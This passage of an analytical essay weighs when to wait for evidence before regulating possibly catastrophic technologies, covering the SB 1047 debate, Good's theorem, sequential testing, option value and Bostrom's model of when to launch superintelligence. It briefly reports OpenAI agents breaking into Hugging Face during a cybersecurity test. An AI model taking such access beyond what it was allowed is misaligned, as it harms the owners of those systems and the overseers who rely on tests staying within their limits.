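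Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter of August 7, 2024 to its author, state senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported rules against "demonstrable risks" such as discrimination and misinformation, but saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She wrote that the standard tests developers would need did not yet exist, and urged the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. She allowed that the dangers of openly released models might justify the precaution, but added that "current evidence suggests otherwise", citing a federal report that advised the government to monitor such models and not restrict them for the time being. If an activity is allowed by default, showing that the evidence does not yet support a restriction is enough to reject it.

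In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified chemical and biological weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also pointed out that the bill required no license or advance approval, so it was much milder than the law on medicines. He wrote that legislators who insisted on waiting until standards were completely clear would never legislate. "Never" is probably too strong, since technical standards do sometimes settle. But Lofgren had not specified what finding would be enough, so it is hard to know when her further study would have ended.

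Newsom's reasons for the veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) were more mixed than his call for empirical evidence suggests. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Much of his complaint was about the bill's design. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions. Wiener replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

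These two criticisms are compatible, since a rule can be too strict in one place and too loose in another. Insofar as the veto rested on them, it was a judgement that the bill was the wrong measure, and someone who thought the danger very likely could agree. But until someone proposed a better measure, the veto left developers free to release models that the bill would have restricted. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" in the previous month, so the demand for evidence mainly held back rules against harms that had not happened yet. He also did not present the decision as value-free. He wrote of protecting people from actual threats "without unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology", which is a judgement about both errors.

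Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was less strict. One version required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down in a critical incident, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025.

### Whose freedom counts

The law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that the principle behind Narayanan and Kapoor's default cannot be right, because taking it seriously would invalidate a massive swath of current law and prevent most new regulation. He accepts that a restriction on AI might still be a mistake, for instance if its likely costs outweighed its likely benefits, but denies that uncertainty alone is enough to rule one out.

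As it stands, this objection may be too hasty. The principle concerns the beliefs behind a law, and many unpopular laws rest on beliefs that few people dispute. A driver can resent a speed limit without denying that fast cars kill people. Drug approval is a harder case for the principle, because it keeps a medicine off the market even when nobody has shown it to be dangerous. A defender of the principle could reply that drug approval rests on a belief no reasonable person rejects, that untested drugs are sometimes harmful. But an advocate of restricting AI can appeal to an equally modest belief, that nobody can yet rule out a catastrophe. If reasonable people accept that too, the principle no longer blocks the restriction, and the dispute is about whether a danger that nobody can rule out is serious enough to justify the restriction.

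A company that releases a dangerous technology puts other people at risk, most of whom have not agreed to it. Liberals have generally allowed the state to stop people from harming others, because people's freedom to live as they choose is worth little if others may harm them at will. Someone exposed to the technology in the ten-year example could therefore invoke the principle to make the same demand of the government as a developer does. If the government permits the technology because the danger is probably small, it is also relying on a controversial belief, which the person who might die can reasonably reject.

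This objection has limits. If nobody could ever impose a risk on others without their consent, nobody could drive a car. People accept the risks of traffic partly because most of them also benefit from it, and a useful technology might likewise benefit the people it endangers. Some of them might die without a cure that the technology would have provided. So a claim not to be harmed without consent does not establish that restriction should be the default, though it does show that both sides can appeal to liberal principles. Whether a technology falls within the freedom a liberal state must respect depends on its effects on other people, which are not yet known.

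Narayanan and Kapoor's default also gives less reason to reject measures that barely restrict anyone. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of such measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, arms control and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as killing at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least five in nine. The package would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.

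Valuing each of these lives at $7 million, the low end of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, gives $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only after ten years, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. The package would still break even if it reduced the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points.

The weak point is the figure of 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley use as an illustration but do not derive. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reject it along with the risk estimates behind it. The package's pandemic measures, however, don't need such a forecast. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and the world has seen roughly one pandemic that bad per century. On those figures, cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their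 pandemic measures would cost less than that.

They also argue that democratic governments could adopt and maintain such a policy, because cost-benefit analysis relies largely on what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk. They estimate that Americans alive today would receive about $517 billion of the benefit, so even a voter who cares nothing about future generations could support it. The method isn't value-neutral, since someone has to choose the price of a life and the discount rate, though it is a serious rival to a default of freedom as a policy that people with different outlooks could accept. Most of the package is public spending, so the argument doesn't show that governments should forbid anything, but it does suggest that a default of freedom is a poor reason to leave a catastrophic risk alone.

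### Doing, allowing and leaving things as they are

A defender of waiting might answer that a government that leaves a technology alone isn't doing anything to anyone. Most people think poisoning someone is worse than failing to give them an antidote.

The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is hard to apply to regulation, because the government is not the only one acting. If the technology is dangerous, the company that releases it does harm rather than merely allowing it. Someone who thinks doing harm is especially bad should therefore want the company to have a strong justification for taking the risk. The government is not entirely passive either, since it enforces the company's contracts and arrests anyone who tries to switch off its machines by force. People also blame a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer more than a passer-by who does the same, because rescuing swimmers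 is the lifeguard's job, and many think protecting citizens is part of a government's job. A libertarian may disagree because they have a different view of what governments are for.

Even if the distinction applies to governments, it gives less weight to a missed danger than to a false alarm of the same size, so it cannot make waiting value-free or even-handed.

Defaulting to the status quo still requires a choice between keeping the law unchanged, which lets a new technology spread, and keeping the world unchanged, which means keeping the technology out. This makes the status quo a less neutral basis for deciding what to allow than it might seem.

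Under TSCA, the EPA could restrict a chemical already on the market only if it found a reasonable basis for concluding that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk. It could restrict a new chemical if there was too little information for a reasoned evaluation and the chemical might pose such a risk. Two equally untested chemicals could therefore be treated differently because one was already on sale when the EPA drew up its list of existing chemicals.

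There can be good reasons to treat products already on sale differently from new ones. Years of use provide some evidence of safety, though not much about slow or rare harms. Businesses and customers also come to depend on a product, so removing it is more disruptive than never having introduced it, which raises the threshold for restricting it. But both reasons need checking case by case, because a product can be on sale without much evidence that it is safe or many people who depend on it.

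Preserving the status quo and protecting liberty are also different defenses of waiting, and they support the same policy only when the technology is already legal. If the technology were banned, someone who valued the status quo would keep the ban until evidence of safety arrived, while someone who valued liberty would lift it unless its supporters could justify it. The liberty defense would also let a company sell a new medicine until somebody showed that it was dangerous. Someone who wants AI to stay unrestricted but is glad that medicines need approval therefore has to explain the difference, perhaps by arguing that ineffective medicines are common or that restrictions on AI would do much more harm. Those may be good arguments, but they depend on comparing the errors in each field.

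Liberty can still justify waiting. Over the full ten years of the example, restriction has the lower expected loss by 31 units, so an official who objects to restriction as such would have to count the intrusion on people's freedom as a loss of more than 31 units. That is about one and a half times the practical benefits at stake, which is large but not absurd. At a 46% chance of danger, the intrusion would have to count for more than about 449 units, nearly half a catastrophe. Some people regard liberty as a right and would refuse to put a number on it, though few would extend that right to a technology almost certain to kill thousands. An official who waits for the sake of liberty may be right, but is making a value judgment, and someone who gives more weight to the safety of the people exposed could restrict the technology on the same evidence.

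## When more evidence is worth the wait

Plenty of people want to wait because they expect to know more in a year or two and think they could decide better then, not because they are concerned about liberty. Decision theorists call this advantage the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. This is the strongest formal argument for waiting, and up to a point it holds however someone weighs false alarms against missed dangers.

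### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A person betting on a horse called Eclipse might know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or might know much more. The probability in each case can be correct given the evidence behind it, yet everyone would rather bet with more information. The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's proof step by step.

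Good's theorem is about an ideal Bayesian agent, who gives every possibility a probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and always picks the act with the highest expected utility. If such an agent can make an observation before choosing, without giving anything up to do so, they should expect to do at least as well by making it as by choosing straight away.

Suppose that in the ten-year example the government has a free test that shows immediately and infallibly whether the technology is dangerous. Without the test, the best policy is restriction, with an expected loss of 19. With the test, the government restricts the technology if it is dangerous, permits it if it is safe, and loses nothing, so the test is worth 19 units.

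The general proof works the same way. Write P(e) for the probability of a test result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of an act a given that result. The two plans are then worth:

- Choose now: the maximum over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)
- Choose after the test: Σ P(e) × [the maximum over a of EU(a | e)]

Someone who chooses before seeing a test result has to pick one act for every possible result. Waiting lets them pick the best act for each result, which is at least as good as the one they would have picked now. So waiting cannot lower expected utility, and it raises it unless the same act would be best whatever the test found. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's intuition for this, that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

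Before Good, Ramsey (1990) had shown in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* that free information is worth having in expectation, though the note stayed unpublished for sixty years after he died. Torsell also credits the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson with a related 1931 argument about repeated bets. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, later extended the result to people whose evidence shifts their probabilities without making them certain of anything, which is the usual situation with hazards.

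Good's theorem holds no matter how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger. A libertarian and a safety campaigner who disagree completely about that could both welcome a free test. So the rule "look at free evidence before you decide" has a good claim to be neutral, in the sense that both could accept it. But a government also needs a policy for the months it spends looking, and the theorem does not provide one.

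### When free evidence does harm

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the main ones: a person's acts must not alter the probabilities of the states they are uncertain about, they must expect to choose consistently later, and their probabilities must obey the usual mathematical rules even over infinitely many possibilities. Good himself added that any loss from gathering the evidence must be negligible.

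Gathering the evidence must also leave the options as good as they were. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first read a free summary that names the villain. Reading the summary spoils the novel. Tests of hazardous technology can have much worse side effects, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

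Free information can also hurt the person who receives it when other people react to it. Wheeler describes a game in which neither player knows which of two states the world is in, and each can expect a payoff of 2. If one player learns the state and the other player knows this, the uninformed player changes strategy and the informed player gets at most 1.5. A regulator may face a similar problem if companies behave differently because they know someone is testing their products.

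*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem can also fail without an opponent, for people who have only a range of probabilities, when they use the plausible decision rules available to them. That matters a good deal under deep uncertainty. But with a single probability and a test that doesn't disturb anything, the theorem holds, and the remaining question is how much is lost by waiting.

### The price of a year

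Suppose the infallible test takes a year. The expected loss for that year is, as before, 5 units under free use and 1.9 under restriction. After that the government knows the answer and loses nothing more.

| Policy | Expected loss at a 5% chance of danger | Expected loss at a 1% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Free use for ten years | 50 | 10 |
| Restriction for ten years | 19 | 19.8 |
| Free use for one year, then act on the test | 5 | 1 |
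| Restriction for one year, then act on the test | 1.9 | 1.98 |

At either probability, both ways of waiting beat a decision that stays fixed for the decade, which is a strong point in favor of waiting. Even at a 5% chance of danger, above the 2% threshold, a government that leaves the technology in free use while it waits does far better than one that restricts it for ten years without learning anything.

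But the default during the wait matters. At 5%, a year of free use causes more than two and a half times the loss of a year of restriction, while at 1% restriction causes nearly twice the loss of free use. The order reverses at about 2%, as it does for a permanent decision, because both losses are a tenth as large over a single year and their ratio is unchanged.

If the test takes longer than a year, each further year in free use adds another 5 units to the loss. After 3.8 years the loss reaches 19, and from then on the government would have done better to restrict the technology for the whole decade without testing. Waiting under restriction can't do worse than restricting for ten years, because the two policies are identical until the result arrives. It can only turn out better, assuming the government can lift the restriction afterwards. At 1%, the same holds for waiting in free use.

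Waiting for a test adds no expected loss when the default policy, the one in place during the wait, is what we would have chosen without the prospect of a test. The test is then free in Good's sense, apart from the expense of running it. When the default looks worse on present evidence, waiting carries an expected loss, and anyone who defends waiting has to show that the information is worth that loss.

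Waiting for more evidence is sometimes worthwhile, because some evidence comes only from use. If the infallible test worked only on a technology already on the market, restriction would rule out learning anything, and the choice would be between a loss of 5 and a loss of 19. The government should then allow the year of free use, although it would restrict the technology if it expected to learn nothing. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026), a mathematical study of choices between two rewards, one of uncertain value, reaches a comparable result. When observations improve as one gets closer, it can be best to approach the uncertain reward purely to learn about it, even if it currently looks somewhat worse. The study also finds that delay is often optimal when the rewards are hard to tell apart and little is lost by waiting. A year in which thousands of people might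 die is a large loss, and the case for waiting fails if the test takes four years.

Free use also produces evidence without any test, since every year either brings a catastrophe or doesn't. In the ten-year example, though, years without a catastrophe never justify continuing free use. One such year lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous from 5% to about 4.5%. Free use for the other nine years then has an expected loss of about 45 units, against about 17 for restriction. After nine years without a catastrophe, the chance of danger is down to about 0.5%, but a dangerous technology would be certain to cause its catastrophe in the final year, so free use still has an expected loss of about 5 units, against about 2 for restriction. This result assumes that a dangerous technology causes its catastrophe within the decade. If the chance of catastrophe were instead the same each year,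 however many years had passed without one, a record of safe years would do more to justify continuing.

The example also assumes that the danger does not grow during the wait and that the test is equally good whenever someone runs it. For AI, either assumption could be wrong. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a choice between pausing AI development early to do safety research and pausing later, when stronger AI systems might make the research more productive. Waiting here means postponing the pause. Knowledge acquired later also has less time to go out of date as capabilities advance. But nobody has that knowledge during the earlier stages of development, and the later pause may be hazardous because the systems are by then more capable. In the paper's model, postponing the pause is worthwhile only if stronger systems make research more productive and early knowledge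 would have gone out of date, and even then the gains must outweigh the protection lost.

### Evidence that changes nothing

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose an immediate, free test catches 80% of dangerous technologies and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. After an alarm, the chance of danger is about 30%, so the government restricts the technology. After a clean result it is about 1.2%, below the threshold, so the government permits it. The expected loss has two parts:

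- False alarms: 95% × 10% × 20 = 1.9
- Missed dangers: 5% × 20% × 1,000 = 10

The total is 11.9, compared with 19 without the test, so the test is worth 7.1 units.

A test that catches only half of the dangers, with the same rate of false alarms, has no value. The government should restrict the technology after an alarm, but it should also do so after a clean result, because the chance of danger is then about 2.8%, which is still above the threshold. The government would have made the same decision without the test, so the loss stays at 19. With these numbers, a test has to catch about two-thirds of dangers to have any value.

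Officials could easily get this wrong, because the weaker test is informative. A clean result lowers the chance of danger from 5% to 2.8%. But a government that took every clean result as permission would have an expected loss of 26.9 (1.9 from false alarms and 25 from missed dangers), so it would be better off without the test. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that people choose the best act after they learn the result.

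Imperfect evidence also justifies a shorter wait. If the 80% test took a year, the expected loss would be 12.6 with the technology restricted in the meantime and 15.7 with it in free use. Allowing free use while waiting beats a decade of restriction only if the result arrives within about 1.9 years, half the limit for an infallible test. Whether a study due in three years is a good reason to leave the technology on the market therefore depends on how many dangers the study would miss.

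### Knowing when to stop

In the example so far, the government runs one test and then decides. More often, evidence arrives gradually, and someone has to judge when there is enough. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the mathematics of this problem to naval gunnery. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two designs of projectile by firing them in pairs, and statisticians fixed the number of firings in advance, perhaps at a thousand. A Navy captain complained that this was wasteful, since an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was clearly better. The economist Milton Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis couldn't solve the problem, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

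Wald's solution, sequential analysis, lets the decision-maker accept one hypothesis, accept the other, or make another observation after each result. In the simplest version, the best rule has two cut-offs. The decision-maker restricts the technology if the probability of danger is above the upper cut-off, permits it if the probability is below the lower one, and keeps testing if it is in between. The cut-offs depend on the loss from each kind of error and the cost of an observation. As observations become more expensive, the range for further testing narrows. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) treats the general problem of choosing among several actions when both wrong actions and sampling are costly.

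Suppose the government can repeat the 80% test as often as it likes, at a cost of 2 units per test, and that the errors are independent. If it permits the technology after one clean result, the expected loss is about 11.6. A second test would cut that to about 4.3, so it is well worth 2 units. After two clean results, the chance of danger is about 0.26% and the expected loss from permitting the technology is only 2.6. Further testing would save less than the 2 units that a third test costs, so the government should stop testing. Someone who thought the catastrophe ten times as bad would want the third test.

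If the first result is an alarm, it takes three clean results in a row to bring the chance of danger back below the threshold. That number depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. A test that misses a danger because it checks the wrong place will probably miss it again, so a second clean result adds very little.

The main drawback of gathering more evidence can be the time it takes. Wald (1950) notes in *Statistical Decision Functions* that observations in agricultural experiments often take so long that making them one at a time could leave the finished experiment almost worthless. His remedy was to make many observations at once, which suggests that a government with several promising tests for a possible catastrophe should run them in parallel, even if some prove unnecessary.

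### Whose losses go into the calculation

Part of this theory is neutral in much the same way as Good's theorem. In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that among all tests with given error rates, Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average. People who want very different error rates can all use that result, but they still have to choose the rates.

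Wald defined the risk of a procedure as the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of experimentation. He called the function that assigns those losses "a datum of the problem", so the statistician has to get it from someone. Later versions also need such a function. *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025) compares two treatments by a rule that limits the worst-case shortfall, but still counts welfare and sampling costs.

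Wald recognized that the losses can be hard to put into numbers. He suggested that for many practical purposes one could classify decisions as right or wrong and count every wrong one as a loss of 1. This still compares the errors, because it treats them as equally bad, and it puts the threshold at 50%. In the ten-year example, an official who counted this way would permit the technology even after the 80% test raised an alarm, so the test would be worth nothing instead of 7.1 units.

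A less extreme disagreement can determine whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a second official accepts every probability in the example but thinks the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm instead of 1,000. This official's threshold is about 17%, so without a test they would permit the technology, with an expected loss of 5. The weaker test, which catches only half of the dangers, would help them because an alarm raises the chance of danger to about 21%, enough for them to restrict the technology. Using the test lowers their expected loss to 4.4.

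So the second official can reasonably leave the technology in free use until the results come. An official who puts the catastrophe at 1,000 units has no reason to wait, because neither result would change the decision and every year of waiting in free use adds 3.1 units to the expected loss of restriction.

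## Harm and restrictions that cannot be undone

The calculations so far assume that a government can change its policy as soon as a test result arrives, but sometimes it can't. Nobody can recall a program that thousands of people have copied, and a temporary ban can outlast the reason for it. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a brief moratorium on AI could become permanent. Later evidence can't improve a decision that nobody can reverse, so a reversible alternative has some extra value, which economists call option value.

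### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined a planner who can preserve a natural area or develop it. Development destroys the area for good, but the planner can still develop a preserved area later. If the planner expects to learn more about the area's value, that is a reason to preserve it for now, even if the planner cares only about the average outcome. Henry (1974) reached the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

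By Good's theorem, the prospect of later evidence can raise the value of preserving the area, but not the value of developing it now. So in an all-or-nothing choice like this one, that prospect can only favor preservation, the reversible option.

Which option is reversible depends on the case. Suppose again that an infallible test of the technology in the ten-year example takes a year and works whether or not anyone is using it. At a 5% chance of danger, restricting the technology during the test has an expected loss of 1.9 units if the government can lift the restriction afterwards. If it can never lift the restriction, the expected loss rises to 19, compared with 5 for a year of free use followed by the right decision. In that case the government should allow the technology during the test, even though the chance of danger is more than twice the usual threshold.

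The opposite happens if nobody can withdraw the technology after its release. At a 1% chance of danger, a government that can reverse either policy should allow free use during the test, as before. But if release is permanent, allowing free use now means allowing it for ten years. The expected loss is then 10 units, compared with 1.98 for a year of restriction, so restriction is better.

| | Restriction can be lifted | Restriction is permanent |
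|---|---|---|
| Technology can be withdrawn | Restrict above about 2% | Restrict above about 17% |
| Technology cannot be withdrawn | Restrict above about 0.2% | Restrict above about 2% |

Throughout the table, a catastrophe is treated as 50 times as bad as ten years without a safe technology. Two people who agree on that ratio and on the probability of danger can still want opposite defaults if one expects a ban to be permanent and the other expects the technology to be permanent.

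Usually nobody knows for certain whether the technology can be withdrawn or the restriction lifted. If the chance of danger is 5% and the technology can be withdrawn, free use during the test becomes the better choice once the restriction has more than about an 18% chance of being permanent. If the chance of danger is 1% and the restriction can be lifted, restriction becomes better once there is more than about an 11% chance that the technology can't be withdrawn. These probabilities are modest, so a vague assurance that "we can always change it later" isn't enough to support either policy.

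Analysts can also easily count irreversibility twice. The 1,000 units of harm already include the permanence of deaths. Option value arises when people cannot change a policy after learning more, so even a terrible harm adds none if they can stop the activity in time.

### The climate debate

In climate policy, both waiting and acting can have effects that are hard to undo. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, which seems to favor cutting emissions early. But a country that replaces its power plants can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild, which seems to favor waiting.

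Kolstad (1996) argued in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* that the permanence of emissions restricts future choices only if people might later want to emit less than zero. Otherwise, they can make up for today's emissions by cutting more later. But people who learn that they overinvested in equipment would often like to undo the investment and can't, so expecting to learn more can be a reason to invest less now.

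Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that the standard conditions for favoring the reversible choice don't hold even in a simple model of warming. Emissions vary by degree, and each year's emissions affect how much harm the next year's will do, so the prospect of learning can justify either higher or lower emissions today. Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, concluded that a policy's sunk costs favor waiting, while the lasting damage it prevents favors acting early. Either effect can be larger, depending on the numbers. Kolstad's argument, for instance, is weaker if warming could pass a point after which no later cut would help.

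The prospect of learning can also affect how much caution is justified even when nothing is irreversible. In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled people consuming something that may prove harmful as it accumulates. If they will know more later, they can adjust then, which is a reason to worry less now. But the news might force them to cut back sharply, and people who want a buffer against that will consume less now.

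For a standard family of utility functions, the second effect is the larger one when a person's prudence, the strength of the wish for such a buffer, is more than twice their aversion to risk. With u as the utility of consumption, the condition is

−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′).

In a common special case, a single number γ measures risk aversion. At consumption c, prudence is then (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Economists often use values of γ of 1 or more for consumption, and when γ is above 1, the prospect of learning is a reason for less precaution now. So two people who agree on all the science, and on how bad each outcome is on average, may draw opposite conclusions from the news that better evidence is coming if their attitudes to risk differ.

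### Adopting AI slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. They find that society should adopt such a technology gradually while learning about its risks. They also find that if the possible damage is large, faster improvement in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage there continues. A planner should move a sector to the new technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That loss depends on the chance that the disaster strikes now, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the value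 lost from then on. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming, so more sectors switch.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

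Faster growth delays adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because more of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of that benefit. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

The long delays in the example also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. At the slower growth rate, it is only about 6% better after ten years, so people lose little by waiting at first. Someone who thinks AI is already much more useful than what it replaces would adopt it sooner.

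Acemoglu and Lensman's main value assumptions are that people can trade damage against output one for one and that the future should be discounted at 4% a year. They acknowledge that the first may not hold for existential risk. By their formula, a 6% discount rate would bring full adoption forward by about twelve years at the slower growth rate, because the planner would care less about damage that continues indefinitely.

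They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and asks what happens if people can learn only from use. If a technology's possible harm in each period is ten times its benefit, then without learning it is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 10%. Learning from use raises that threshold to about 18% in Gans's two-period model, if the planner can withdraw the technology after the first period and doesn't discount the second. The threshold is higher because, if the technology proves safe, the second period brings a benefit without the risk.

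If adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes an optimistic planner more cautious, because a smaller start can reveal the danger while committing fewer users to the technology. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise reject the technology, may allow a small trial. Gans therefore limits the case for slow adoption to harms that people can discover without widespread use. Laboratory tests may be enough to find a chemical hazard, but they are less likely to show how millions of students will respond to a tutoring program.

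### Deaths during the delay

In these models, delay reduces output, but Bostrom focuses on the deaths it could allow. He estimates that 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of these deaths if it went well, and compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

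His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. So even a modest gain in lifespan would justify a large risk of extinction, if the only aim were to maximize the expected remaining years of people now alive.

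A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting for safety research. Bostrom adds this by letting the risk at launch fall by a fixed fraction each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g). Starting from an initial risk p₀, the best time to launch is

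t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. Put another way, the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). At that point, another year of research would save no more expected life than people would lose by dying before the launch. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
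|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Bostrom finds that the longest delays are justified when research makes steady but moderate progress. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. Most of the delays he finds justified are under ten years, though they can be much longer when the initial risk is very high.

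The best delay also depends on how people value the years they might gain. If the risk falls by 5% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delay from about 9 years to about 15, because a long life after the launch counts for less. If each year after the launch is also twice as good as a year now, the best delay falls to about 6 years. A higher discount rate speeds up adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model but delays the launch in the simplest version of Bostrom's. Discounting reduces the weight of the lasting damage in their model, where the benefit is immediate, and of the lasting benefit in his, where the danger is immediate.

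Bostrom then considers a pause after the system exists but before its release. He assumes that safety research is fastest at that stage, because researchers can study the real system, and often finds that the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people can test the system, the best plan is to launch sooner when tests go well and later when they don't, rather than on a fixed date.

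One of Bostrom's assumptions makes delay look more deadly than it is. He assumes a constant yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 1% a year. The rates differ because most people who can expect to live another 40 years are unlikely to die in the next few. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, using a death rate of 1% in the same formula raises the best delay from 9 years to about 23 and lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 15%. The death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the best delay is probably somewhat shorter than 23 years. Someone who shares all of Bostrom's values could accept this objection, because it concerns the facts.

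### Who counts, and who decides

Bostrom says he considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study first, and that the disclaimer lets him disown a reckless conclusion that policymakers may still take literally.

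Leaving out future people makes a large difference. If each living person valued humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of their own life, and humanity would survive if nobody launched superintelligence, the limit in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 49%. Under the same assumptions, when the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay rises from about 9 years to about 25, even with Bostrom's high death rate. For the limit to fall to 1%, each person would have to value humanity's survival at about 135,000 years of their own life. Longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future, could easily accept that figure because they think trillions of people may live after us. Others may care about humanity's future but find the figure absurd.

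The model also doesn't account for how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that one can read the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost nobody would accept the second bargain, and anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should think the first is even worse, because it would probably leave no one to carry on. A defender could reasonably answer that killing most people for the benefit of a few is wrong in a way that taking a shared risk isn't, but that answer relies on a moral consideration that the life-expectancy calculation leaves out.

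Häggström also objects that the model mostly measures well-being and leaves out what people want. He guesses that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people's answers might change if they or their children were dying. Bostrom considers people who value each extra year less as their lives get longer, and finds that they should wait somewhat longer. But someone who doesn't want to live for centuries would need a different model.

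Even among people now alive, no launch date suits everyone. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the very poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while the young and healthy can wait longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to favor launching sooner. Some people think a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little, which favors launching later because the young have more to lose. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age would be very different if people stayed healthy.

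Häggström thinks that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. The omission is more striking given Bostrom's surgery analogy, since patients normally decide whether to have an operation. But requiring consent before a launch makes delay the default until a majority agrees, and people who would have chosen an earlier launch may die before then without having consented to the delay. One could still argue that exposing people to a new danger requires their permission in a way that leaving them with an old one doesn't. That argument again relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which someone with a terminal illness might not accept.

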